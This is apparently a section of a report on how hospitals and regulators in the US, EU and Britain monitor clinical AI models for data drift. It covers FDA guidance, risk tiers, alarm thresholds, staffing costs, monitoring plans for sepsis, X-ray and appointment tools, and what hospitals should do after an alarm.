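| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA treats as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicting the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicting death during the operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements |
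| Choosing a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Choosing a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

The FDA counts software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a medical device, because it thinks people under time pressure are more likely to follow a computer's suggestion without checking it.

Basing oversight on how quickly one wrong prediction can hurt a patient is sensible, but it doesn't account for how long drift can stay hidden. Errors in a sepsis model can show up within days. Outcome labels for the veterans' risk algorithm take 90 days, and a model that predicts heart attacks over several years could drift for years before the outcomes showed it. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices warns that users may be less likely to notice a decline when a model predicts a future event, because the clinicians who see the prediction may not be the ones who see what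 happens to the patient. Some of the models that most need input monitoring may therefore get the least oversight.

Models that hospitals build for themselves are another difficulty. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Purely administrative software, such as Mount Sinai's model for missed appointments, would probably fall outside the device rules.

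### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of AI devices should include when they apply to sell them. It asks manufacturers to look for changes in a device's performance after sale, and for changes in its inputs and surroundings that could affect performance. A monitoring plan might cover:

- changes in the patients or in how common the disease is
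- shifts in the input data
- faults in the data pipeline, such as missing values, duplicate records and the wrong type of data
- changes in who uses the device and how

The security agencies gave similar advice four months later. The third item includes the missing inputs that Kopanitsa found to be associated with worsening calibration. The FDA also recognises that not every shift raises concerns about harm, and it expects manufacturers to consider the effect on safety. It wants plans to identify changes "in a timely fashion" but sets no interval.

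Whether a manufacturer has to submit a plan depends on how the device reaches the market:

- **510(k)** is for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan, unless the rules for that type of device call for one.
- **De Novo** is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA may make a plan compulsory for that type of device from then on.
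- **Premarket approval** is for the devices with the highest risk. The FDA may make a plan a condition of approval.

Monitoring requirements rise with risk, but most AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, where the requirements are weakest. Manufacturers on every route must still follow quality rules and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Those reports are a poor way to find drift, for the reasons seen in the case reports. The FDA generally does not check compliance with the quality rules when it reviews a 510(k) application.

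The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began that month. The guidance was previously on the FDA's B-list, for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. Even a final version would be a non-binding recommendation.

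The draft also treats drift as a possible result of a cyberattack, warning that attackers could "slightly shift the input data over time". This conflicts with the security agencies' rule that gradual change points to natural drift. A manufacturer that followed both documents would have to investigate gradual changes as possible attacks too.

Detecting drift is only useful if someone is then allowed to repair the model, and a repaired device may need new permission from the FDA. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), offers manufacturers a way to avoid the delay of seeking it. The manufacturer describes in advance the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA accepts this plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each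 one.

A maker of mammography AI could, for example, plan to reset its alert threshold whenever a machine's software changes. That would suit the fault in Scotland, but only if someone had foreseen it. In *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) similarly object that such plans handle expected changes well but struggle with unpredictable changes in practice and patients.

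The FDA also asked how monitoring works in practice in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for public comment that closed on 1 December 2025. The agency asked which measures people use, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. It was particularly interested in methods already in use at scale. The request proposed no policy, but it suggests that the FDA had no accepted definition of a harmful decline.

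### Europe and Great Britain

The European Union's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to actively collect data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risk. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Manufacturers must update a safety report at least every two years for class IIa and at least every year for classes IIb and III.

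Those deadlines apply to reports, not to checks of the data. If a laboratory changed a test kit the week after the annual report, the next report could be almost a year away, although the manufacturer would have to report a serious incident much sooner. Hospitals that make devices for their own use are exempt from many of the regulation's requirements, but they must review their experience with a device and correct any problems.

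The EU's AI Act goes further by giving hospitals duties as well. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues expect it to classify most AI medical devices as high-risk (*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift*, 2026). The provider, usually the manufacturer, must design a high-risk system to stay suitably accurate throughout its life and must collect data on its performance after sale. A hospital that uses the system is a "deployer" and must monitor it according to the instructions, tell the provider about risks, and make sure that any input data the hospital controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. The hospital must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

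This arrangement fits the way drift happens better than a duty on the manufacturer alone, because a hospital that changes its glucose units can see the change and the manufacturer can work out how it affects the model. But the arrangement depends heavily on the manufacturer's instructions. If the manufacturer does not specify which inputs to check, the hospital could follow the instructions exactly and still miss the drift.

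None of these duties applied to AI in medical devices as of December 2026. They take effect in August 2027 under the Act's original timetable, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

In Great Britain, rules on monitoring medical devices after sale took effect in June 2025. They require manufacturers to have a plan for collecting data, to investigate and report serious incidents, and to write periodic safety reports. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the rules. Drift may also break data protection law. Rotalinti and colleagues point to guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office that an AI system must remain statistically accurate after deployment, because drift that harms people without justification could make the use of their data unfair.

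The main texts differ in who has to monitor and in whether they mention inputs:

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who monitors | What they monitor | How often | Are inputs named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Binding | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | When they occur | No |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Not binding | Manufacturer | Performance, inputs, patients and users | No interval | Yes, including missing values |
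| EU medical device regulation | Binding | Manufacturer | Quality, performance and safety | Reports every one or two years from class IIa upwards | No |
| EU AI Act | In force, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices | Manufacturer and hospital | Performance and operation in use | No interval | Yes, for data the hospital controls |
| Post-market rules in Great Britain | Binding | Manufacturer | Safety and performance | Periodic reports, more often for higher risks | No |

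Only the FDA draft lists shifts in the input data as something to monitor. The AI Act includes a related duty to keep inputs representative, but a hospital could try to meet it with one careful check before deployment. So far, no binding text in the table clearly requires the direct analysis of inputs that the security agencies recommend for healthcare.

### How risk categories work

Regulators need some way to decide which software deserves more attention. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a scheme in 2014 that combines the patient's condition with the weight of the software's output in the decision. Category IV has the greatest impact on patients and category I the least:

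| Patient's condition | Output is used to treat or diagnose | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Sepsis is a critical condition, and a score that prompts a nurse to call a doctor drives what happens next, so it would be in category III. If the same score started antibiotics without a doctor's decision, it would be in category IV. If it only appeared on a chart among other numbers, with no alert, it would probably be in category II. The model and its inputs could be identical in all three cases, so a hospital that adds an alert to a score should reconsider how closely to monitor it.

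The FDA is considering something similar for generative AI, which produces text or images. Its August discussion paper (FDA, 2026) covers risk assessment and monitoring after sale. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper ranks devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, which represents businesses, supports the approach but wants it refined. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, so a final policy could be quite different.

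Both schemes measure how bad an error would be, not how likely drift is. For example, a model that relies on when doctors order lactate tests is far more exposed to changes in hospital habits than one that relies on age and long-standing diagnoses, but both could be in category III. Rotalinti and colleagues account for the likelihood of drift by recommending closer monitoring for models trained on little data or used where practice changes quickly. Models trained on large, stable datasets, or used with patients who change little, may need few updates.

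### When a drift is significant

The review by Rotalinti and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to say when drift should lead to action. It gives the consensus of an MHRA-hosted group that included regulators, clinicians, data scientists and people from industry. The group judges drift by its speed, direction, size, cause and impact. Impact includes harm to patients, legal duties, unequal effects on different groups and extra work for staff.

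The group does not propose a universal unit or threshold. A manufacturer might measure drift by the fall in AUROC, the change in calibration, or the number of patients whose care would change. It should set two limits in advance, one that serves as a warning and a higher one that requires action. A sudden, large drift in a system for diagnosis or triage might justify suspending it and notifying the authorities. Closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough for a slow, small drift in a screening tool.

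Counting the patients whose care would change seems the most useful of these measures, because it takes the threshold into account. In the Clalit case, a limit on the average change in score would not have identified the patients near a threshold.

The categories for speed are harder to apply. The group roughly defines gradual drift as taking perhaps 5 to 10 years and abrupt drift as appearing within days or weeks, but much of the drift described so far falls between the two. Kopanitsa's sepsis model lost much of its calibration in under two years, and the effect of Clalit's new test kit spread over 18 months. A hospital that treated everything slower than a few weeks as gradual could wait too long to respond.

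The group suggests that staff first check whether performance has fallen, then look for changes in patients or measurements, and finally review the labels. This order keeps staff from spending time on harmless shifts, but it means waiting for outcome labels before looking for a cause. For a model whose labels take 90 days, it would be better to look for a cause as soon as the inputs change and measure performance when the labels arrive.

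Al-Horani and Tadesse propose investigating when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.1 and retraining when it exceeds 0.2. They would also require a review if the AUROC falls by more than 5%, the calibration slope deviates by more than 20%, or the Brier score rises by more than 15%. These thresholds are the reviewers' own suggestions, and they tell hospitals to adjust them to suit their patients and tolerance for risk.

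Kopanitsa's four systems provide a rough test of the AUROC and calibration limits. None would have crossed either limit in the first six months. In the later period, Systems A and B would have crossed the calibration limit and System D the AUROC limit. The two measures therefore work better together than either does alone, but they would have missed the early decline in calibration, which was already too large to attribute to chance.

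The PSI limits are more doubtful. In a batch of 90 patients, sampling noise alone gives an average PSI of about 0.1, so a small unit could be investigating constantly. Retraining whenever the PSI passes 0.2 would also be unwise if the cause were a wrong unit of measurement or a faulty scale. In Al-Horani and Tadesse's decision table, however, a person reviews the cause before any decision to recalibrate the model or return to an older version.

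### What hospitals report

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, together published guidance for hospitals on using AI responsibly. They recommend that hospitals test AI tools locally, monitor them after deployment in proportion to their risk, and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals decide how often to check their tools. Its main advantage over the device rules is that it also covers software the FDA does not regulate.

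Surveys suggest that many hospitals do some checking of their models. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, January 2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey on information technology. They found that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

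The federal office for health information technology reported from the 2024 survey that about seven in ten hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records, and that about four in five of those did some evaluation or monitoring after deployment.

These figures are best treated as an upper limit on how many hospitals monitor their models continuously. A hospital that compares a model's AUROC with the published value once a year and one that charts missing inputs every day could both truthfully report that they evaluate their models. The person answering for a whole hospital also may not know what each department does. The surveys therefore give a reasonable idea of how many hospitals check their models at all, but not of how many would notice a new test kit within a week.

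### Who was expected to monitor

Interviews give a better idea of what the checking involves. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 people for 30 to 60 minutes each. Ten worked in clinical informatics, five worked in law, policy or ethics, three worked in computer science, and three were clinicians. Nineteen were in the United States.

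Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan anywhere, even at large academic institutions. Nearly all participants discussed drift or other problems with data and models, so ignorance does not explain the lack of monitoring. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that nobody had monitored anything about five years earlier, and that staff then decided to check each model at least once a year because that was better than nothing. At another large academic centre, staff compared a model's overall performance at some later date with the published results.

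A few teams did more. One informatician said their team regularly calculated drift and tried to retrain its models when drift crossed an alarm threshold. The predictions always drifted, the informatician said, with the seasons and even with the day of the week. Another interviewee had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed by chance that the data made no sense. The system was apparently an ordinary one and not an AI model, but any model using its results would have received the same errors.

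When the interviewers asked who should do the monitoring, people tended to name someone else:

- **Machine-learning researchers** build the models, but one said it was not a researcher's role to make sure that deployment went well.
- **IT departments** run the systems, but interviewees described them as overloaded with old software and "too busy keeping the lights on".
- **Clinicians** see the patients, but they may lack the time and training to judge a model, and each sees too few cases to recognise a pattern.

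A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to catch every error to sending off a whole football team except the goalkeeper. In the Michigan case, nurses' complaints did lead to the model being switched off, but those nurses were facing a surge of alerts. When a model instead starts missing a few more patients, staff have little to notice or complain about.

Staff turnover makes this worse. One informatician described training junior engineers, who then left for better-paid jobs and took their knowledge of the models with them. A hospital with a sound monitoring plan could still lose the only person who knows why a threshold was chosen.

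Owens and colleagues also blame incentives. Interviewees said that institutions feared being "left behind" and so put new tools ahead of maintaining old ones. The researchers suggest that hospitals may also benefit from not knowing about failures, since an institution is not always liable for harm it never knew about. This is plausible, but the interviews support it less well. They show that people knew about the risks and gave them low priority, which could happen without any wish to avoid liability. No published quotation describes a hospital that decided against monitoring for that reason.

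The sample is small, and the researchers recruited interviewees through personal contacts, academic websites and recommendations from other interviewees. All of them had some involvement in academic research. This probably makes the findings too favourable, because such people tend to work at institutions with more money and expertise than an ordinary community hospital.

Several interviewees suggested borrowing from other fields. One wanted something like a car's service manual that would call for checks of data drift and performance every three months. Another pointed to US rules that require each clinical laboratory to have a named director and to check tests locally, even if the FDA has approved them. The director can delegate the work but remains responsible for it. Making a named person responsible would address the main complaint in the interviews more directly than a new statistical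 test would.

### The cost for small hospitals

Small hospitals may have the greatest need to monitor their AI models, but they are the least able to do it. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins, and those in larger health systems, were more likely to evaluate models on their own data. A policy expert told Owens and colleagues that developers watch how a model works at a large academic centre but have no idea how it works at a community centre in southern Idaho. Owens and colleagues also cite an analysis of studies of diagnostic AI in which 71% used data from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states were not represented. A rural hospital's patients may therefore differ from a model's training data even before any drift occurs.

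Small patient numbers are a further obstacle. A hospital with ten septic patients a month would need five months to collect 50 cases, and the margin of error on a sensitivity of 80% would still be about 11 percentage points. Al-Horani and Tadesse recommend retraining every 6 to 12 months with at least 5,000 patient encounters, but a hospital with 1,500 admissions a year would need more than three years to collect that many for a model used only on admitted patients.

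The main cost is likely to be staff time, not software. Suppose a hospital has 20 models and each raises one alarm a week, about as often as the leukaemia laboratory's monitor flagged a sample. If each alarm takes two hours to investigate, the work fills a 40-hour week. A large health system can afford to hire someone for this. A small hospital may have only a few IT staff, and one of them would have to give up other work that affects patients, such as keeping the electronic record running.

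Small hospitals could reduce their monitoring work by sharing it with a supplier. A supplier that serves hundreds of hospitals could count missing inputs and alerts at each one and contact any hospital whose figures suddenly change. It would not need patients' names, and it could detect a faulty software update much sooner than any single hospital because it would see the same change in many places. Someone at the hospital would still need to explain a local change, such as a new laboratory contract. A hospital that cannot spare anyone to answer the supplier's questions or check outcomes should be cautious about using a model whose errors could seriously harm patients.

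## Decision analysis: how monitoring should tighten as errors cost more

The security agencies advise closer monitoring where the stakes are higher, but monitoring takes staff time that many hospitals don't have. Whether it is worth that time depends largely on how much harm a hospital avoids by finding a fault sooner, which a simple model can estimate.

### What each day of delay costs

Suppose a change in the data suddenly raises a model's error rate. Then:

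expected harm before correction = predictions per day × added error rate × harm per error × days until correction

days until correction = label delay + days to gather a large enough sample + days to respond

The delays add up because staff must wait for the outcome of the last patient in the sample before they can measure performance and respond. The response can be slow too. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that banks check a new model by hand before using it. Together with late labels, these checks can extend the time between suspecting a problem and confirming it to six months or longer.

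If the error rate climbs steadily instead of jumping, the harm grows with the square of the time taken to correct the fault, so halving that time avoids three-quarters of the harm.

Kopanitsa reports the volumes and label delays of the four systems described earlier. The daily volumes in the table are based on an assumed 24 months of use for each system. Some ran for only 18 months, so their daily volumes could be up to a third higher.

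| System | Predictions a day | Longest label delay | Predictions during the delay | New patients during the delay | Days to see 100 patients with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (move to intensive care) | 1,700 | 3 days | 5,100 | 430 | 8 |
| B (sepsis) | 562 | 14 days | 7,900 | 500 | 42 |
| C (outpatient diagnosis) | 132 | 56 days | 7,400 | 5,700 | 7 |
| D (risk from scans) | 93 | 30 days | 2,800 | 2,300 | 11 |

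The last column treats the published outcome rates as shares of patients.

Despite its much shorter delay, System A exposes more predictions than System D. System D exposes about five times as many patients as System A, and System C exposes the most patients. Counting patients seems better when repeated predictions concern the same decision. System A, for example, scores each patient about 12 times, so a patient it misses at noon may still cross the threshold that evening.

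For System B, waiting for enough septic patients takes three times as long as the longest label delay, so faster diagnosis would help only a little. Monitoring for missing or late inputs could give a warning weeks earlier.

Input tests don't have to wait for labels, but they still need a sample. Kore and colleagues needed 4,000 X-rays to detect an increase in male patients, which would take 4 days to collect at a hospital that does 1,000 a day and 80 days at one that does 50. Both hospitals would have X-rayed 4,000 patients by then. If staff then took a week to respond, another 7,000 patients at the large hospital and 350 at the small one would be exposed to any resulting errors.

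A small hospital could test 500 images every 10 days instead, but would miss subtler changes. Kore and colleagues suggest choosing between frequency and sensitivity according to how much the tool affects care, how often staff use it and how stable its patient population is.

### Severity is only one factor

The IMDRF categories depend on the patient's condition and the weight of the software's output. The model adds volume and delay. It also shows why reversibility and a clinician's chance to catch an error matter, because both change the harm per error:

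harm per error = chance that nobody catches it in time × harm if nobody does

Suppose an uncaught error does 100 units of harm with one tool and 20 with another. If clinicians catch 95% of the first tool's errors and none of the second's, the average harm per error is 5 units for the first and 20 for the second, so the second tool needs closer monitoring even though its uncaught errors do less harm.

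Monitoring should also be tighter when errors are harder to reverse. A clinic can fix a scheduling error by rebooking the patient, but doctors can't undo a delay in giving antibiotics to a patient with sepsis.

Hospitals should be careful about assuming that clinicians will catch errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, warns that a person in the loop is not enough if that person cannot reliably detect errors, lacks time to examine the output or receives too many recommendations. Missed cases are the hardest to catch because they trigger no alert.

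### What an early alarm is worth

To decide whether to add a monitor, a hospital can compare its costs with the harm it would avoid in an average year:

harm avoided per year = harmful shifts per year × share the monitor catches early × harm per day × days saved

If a harmful shift makes a sepsis model miss five more of every 100 septic patients, then at System B's volume of about 2.4 septic patients a day, the model misses one additional patient roughly every eight days. If the hospital waits for 100 labelled cases and then takes a week to respond, correction takes 63 days, and the model misses seven or eight additional patients. If a count of late laboratory results raises an alarm after two days, correction takes nine days, and the model misses about one additional patient.

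Suppose such shifts happen once every two years and the monitor catches half of them. It would then prevent about 1.6 missed cases a year. If it also raises one false alarm a week and each takes two hours to investigate, the hospital spends 104 hours a year on false alarms, or about 65 hours for each missed case prevented.

Many hospitals would probably accept that. But the answer depends heavily on the shift rate, the catch rate and the size of the added error, which are all illustrative. If harmful shifts came once every ten years, preventing each case would take about 325 hours.

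Switching off a useful tool can do far more harm than investigating an alarm. In the San Diego study by Boussina and colleagues, the death rate among septic patients was 1.9 percentage points below the projection. That is about 22 fewer deaths among 1,152 patients over 145 days, or roughly one a week. If the model caused the whole difference, which the study could not establish, shutting it down for a week after a false alarm would lead to about one additional death.

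A model that has become worse may still be better than no model. For example, one that used to catch 80% of septic patients and now catches 75% still helps most of them. When errors are more harmful, weaker signs of drift are therefore worth investigating, but switching the model off requires stronger evidence.

### Three tools compared

The same reasoning leads to different monitoring plans for an appointment model, an X-ray triage tool and a sepsis alert. The triage tool here moves X-rays with a suspected urgent finding to the front of the queue, and a radiologist still reads every image.

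Suppose an investigation takes two hours. It is worthwhile if the chance that the signal reflects a harmful shift, multiplied by the harm that early action would avoid, exceeds two hours of staff time. The last two rows of this table are illustrative:

| | Appointment model | X-ray triage tool | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an error | Empty slot or crowded clinic | Urgent X-ray waits in the queue | Late or unnecessary antibiotics |
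| Who could catch it | Scheduler | Radiologist reading the queue | Nurse or doctor who suspects sepsis |
| Label delay | Same day | One or two days | Up to two weeks |
| Harm avoided by early action, in staff hours | 10 | 100 | 640 |
| Chance of a harmful shift that justifies investigating | 20% | 2% | 0.3% |

The sepsis figure assumes that the hospital would spend 100 hours of staff time to prevent one missed case and that early action prevents 6.4 missed cases. The X-ray figure assumes that early action prevents 10 delayed readings and that the hospital would spend 10 hours of staff time to prevent each one.

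If staff followed the sepsis threshold literally, they would investigate about 320 signals for each real fault. Few people would look carefully at the 300th, so staff attention is the practical limit. A hospital should choose a few signals that point to specific faults instead of testing every input separately.

A possible plan for each tool follows, again with illustrative numbers:

| | Appointment model | X-ray triage tool | Sepsis alert |
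|---|---|---|---|
| Single-patient checks | Required fields are present | Correct body part and view, known scanner software | Units, plausible range, missing values and age of each result |
| Batch tests | Weekly average predicted risk | Weekly share of X-rays flagged, plus an image test after scanner changes | Daily counts of missing and late inputs, and daily share of patients with an alert |
| Labelled samples | Attendance records | Radiologists' reports, plus 50 X-rays a month read without the AI's result | Confirmed cases, plus weekly review of patients treated for infection without an alert |
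| Alarm threshold | Predicted and actual rates differ by 3 points for two weeks | Share flagged moves 3 points from its usual 8% | Late lactate results double in a day, or the alert share is unusual for two days |
| Fallback | Ordinary reminders and no overbooking | Order of urgency on the doctor's request | Previous version, or a simple screen based on vital signs |

A clinic with 5,000 appointments a week, 19% of them missed, can measure the missed share to within about 1.1 percentage points. A three-point gap is therefore unlikely to be chance, and requiring the gap to last two weeks avoids an investigation every time a storm keeps patients away. A department that takes 1,400 X-rays a week, 8% of them flagged, can measure the flagged share to within about 1.4 points.

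The sepsis alert needs a more selective labelled sample. Suppose 67 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, the model catches 80% of them, and one in five flagged patients has sepsis. The model leaves 732 patients unflagged, of whom only 13 have sepsis, so a random review of 50 unflagged patients would find about one missed case. Reviewing patients who received blood cultures and antibiotics without an alert would find more, but would still miss anyone whom neither the model nor the staff recognised.

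The plan for the triage tool works only while radiologists read every image, because their reports are its fastest source of labels.

### How health systems sort their tools

Several health systems already match oversight to risk. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe one such scheme, at a large system in the US Southeast and Midwest, in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*. A data scientist first asks ten screening questions, including whether an error could do more than minor harm and whether monitoring the tool would take advanced expertise. If every answer is no, the tool is classed as low-risk. Otherwise it gets a longer review. A committee decides whether a high-risk tool can go ahead, needs a pilot first or should not be used. About half the tools reviewed so far have been low-risk.

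A tool's risk rating in the scheme depends partly on a clinician's chance to catch errors. A tool that could do more than minor harm can still count as moderate-risk if the surrounding workflow controls the danger well enough.

Every tool in use also has a named owner, who must regularly confirm that its purpose, data and workflows have not changed substantially and that it still brings the expected benefit. These checks are inexpensive and make someone responsible, but they rely on the owner hearing about changes. For tools with specific known risks, the owner must also say how to evaluate each risk. High-risk tools need regular user training as well.

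Wells and colleagues decided against a single numerical risk score because the necessary data rarely exist and averaging can hide one serious danger. A proposal by academic researchers illustrates a related problem. Kumar, Sporn and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance*, rate a tool from 0 to 1 on clinical impact (CI), data sensitivity (DS) and how much the hospital depends on it (OD), then combine the ratings:

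R = √(CI² + DS² + OD²)

The scheme sorts tools into five tiers, with appointment reminders in the lowest, AI-assisted radiology screening in the middle and sepsis intervention systems in the highest, which starts at a score of 0.8. But a reminder system with no clinical impact and ratings of 0.6 on the other two scales would score 0.85, enough for the highest tier. Data sensitivity is a good reason to protect a tool's records, but it is little help in deciding how often to test for drift.

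Stanford Health Care divides monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact, according to what could fail (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*). Integrity monitoring covers software errors and side effects of changes to other hospital systems, and impact monitoring checks whether the tool still benefits clinicians and patients. Each plan names the measures, when to review them, who must act and how. This approach comes closest to the plans above, although Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost are an obstacle for health systems with few resources.

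Duke University Health System's series of checkpoints covered 52 models when Duke's team published the scheme, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. Continuous monitoring is much less common in such schemes than risk assessment. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, found some form of risk assessment in 17 of 19 governance frameworks, but only three of the eight written for individual organisations stressed continuous monitoring of the algorithm.

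### The case against monitoring everything continuously

Even if higher stakes justify more monitoring, monitoring every tool as closely as possible may not be safest, because staff who receive many false alarms learn to ignore them. Solozobov warns that false alarms can also lead to needless retraining. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement says that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues for a targeted, low-cost approach because badly designed regulation could delay lifesaving tools or add unnecessary costs.

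These are much better reasons to ration monitoring than to go without it. Suppose a hospital has 20 tools and its clinicians can review 100 cases a month. If it gives each tool five reviews, the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% is about 35 percentage points, so it learns almost nothing about any of them. If it instead gives 50 reviews to each of its two most dangerous tools, the margin falls to about 11 points, which is small enough to reveal a serious failure. The hospital can monitor the other 18 using automated software checks and the outcomes it already records.

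Staff can save more work by choosing which cases to review. Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling those where the model is least certain, since it is often weakest there. This helps staff find errors, but simply averaging the results would make the model look worse than it is. To estimate the overall error rate, staff need either a random sample or a correction for how they chose the cases.

### Sharing the work between hospitals

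Besides sharing the work with a supplier, small hospitals can pool their data. Twenty hospitals that each take 50 X-rays a day could collect 4,000 in four days, whereas one hospital alone would need 80 days. But pooling can hide a local fault. If a new scanner affects 40% of the images at one hospital, it affects only 2% of the combined set. A shared service should therefore also compare each hospital with the others.

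A 2026 simulation, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested part of this idea. Researchers ran stored chest X-rays through two commercial AI products at two National Health Service trusts in Britain, with 898 images at one trust and 564 at the other. Software processed the images locally and sent only summary figures to a central dashboard, where they appeared after 20 seconds on average.

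**Inputs.** The software converted each image to numbers and flagged those far from the average. It flagged 78 of 898 images at the first site, and the researchers attributed about 90% of these to positioning, implants, artefacts and similar issues. This suggests that the method can find unusual images. But the number flagged is not evidence of drift, because the threshold would flag nearly a tenth of the images in almost any collection.

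To monitor each product's outputs, the researchers used CUSUM charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report a given finding, such as a mass in the chest, after adjusting for age and sex. The charts signaled a change for three findings with one product and one with the other. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. A product with 20 findings, each charted in both directions, would produce about two false alarms on average.

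Four readers at each of two sites accepted or rejected the AI's results in ten sessions over three months. Their agreement with the AI was stable at one site. At the other, it rose from about 70% to just over 80% in the fitted model, although no single reader's chart crossed its alarm limit. The readers may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The study had no outcome labels, so its data cannot show which happened. Tracking agreement is still useful because a plan that relies on clinicians to catch errors fails if they begin to accept everything.

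The simulation shows that two hospitals can run the same monitor without sharing patients' images. The researchers didn't introduce a harmful shift, so they couldn't measure how quickly the monitor would find one. The software analysed each site separately, so sharing a dashboard gave the hospitals no extra statistical power. The input and output results come from only one site. The researchers, several of whom work for the company that makes the platform, did not measure its cost or test any response to an alarm.

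### What to do after an alarm

An alarm protects patients only if someone responds, so the plan needs to name that person in advance. IHI describes organisations that assign a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist to each model. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, recommends explicit criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring a tool.

For a sepsis alert, the response could run as follows:

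1. **On the same day,** the IT specialist looks for missing data, wrong units and recent changes to software or laboratory tests. If an input is plainly wrong, staff correct it or stop the affected predictions without waiting for labels.
2. **Within two or three days,** clinicians review a sample of recent cases. If one alert in five is usually correct, 100 reviewed alerts should contain about 20 correct ones, give or take eight. Finding only five would indicate a serious fault, but finding 17 would settle little.
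3. **While the review continues,** the clinician warns users and may ask for extra checks on patients the model could be missing. If the cause is clear, the team can adjust the threshold or restore the previous version.
4. **If the review confirms serious harm,** the team switches the model off and starts the fallback.
5. **When the outcome labels arrive,** the data scientist checks whether the decision was right and adjusts the alarm threshold if necessary.

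Kopanitsa likewise has teams investigate and take corrective action before outcome labels arrive, then use the labels to confirm whether the action was right. A team that waited for full confirmation before acting would lose most of the time gained from an early alarm.

The criteria should include both a limit on how far performance may fall from its original level and a minimum the model must meet to stay in use. Dolin and colleagues describe separate tests for the two. *AEGIS* uses a similar pair of limits to decide whether an update to a sepsis model is approved, conditionally approved, sent for clinical review, or rejected. In its tests, drift between sites led to conditional approval, while a fall below the fixed performance reference led to clinical review.

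A fixed reference matters because small losses can accumulate. If a hospital compares each update only with the one before and accepts a fall of 0.01 in the AUROC, five updates could take the model from 0.80 to 0.75 without triggering a review.
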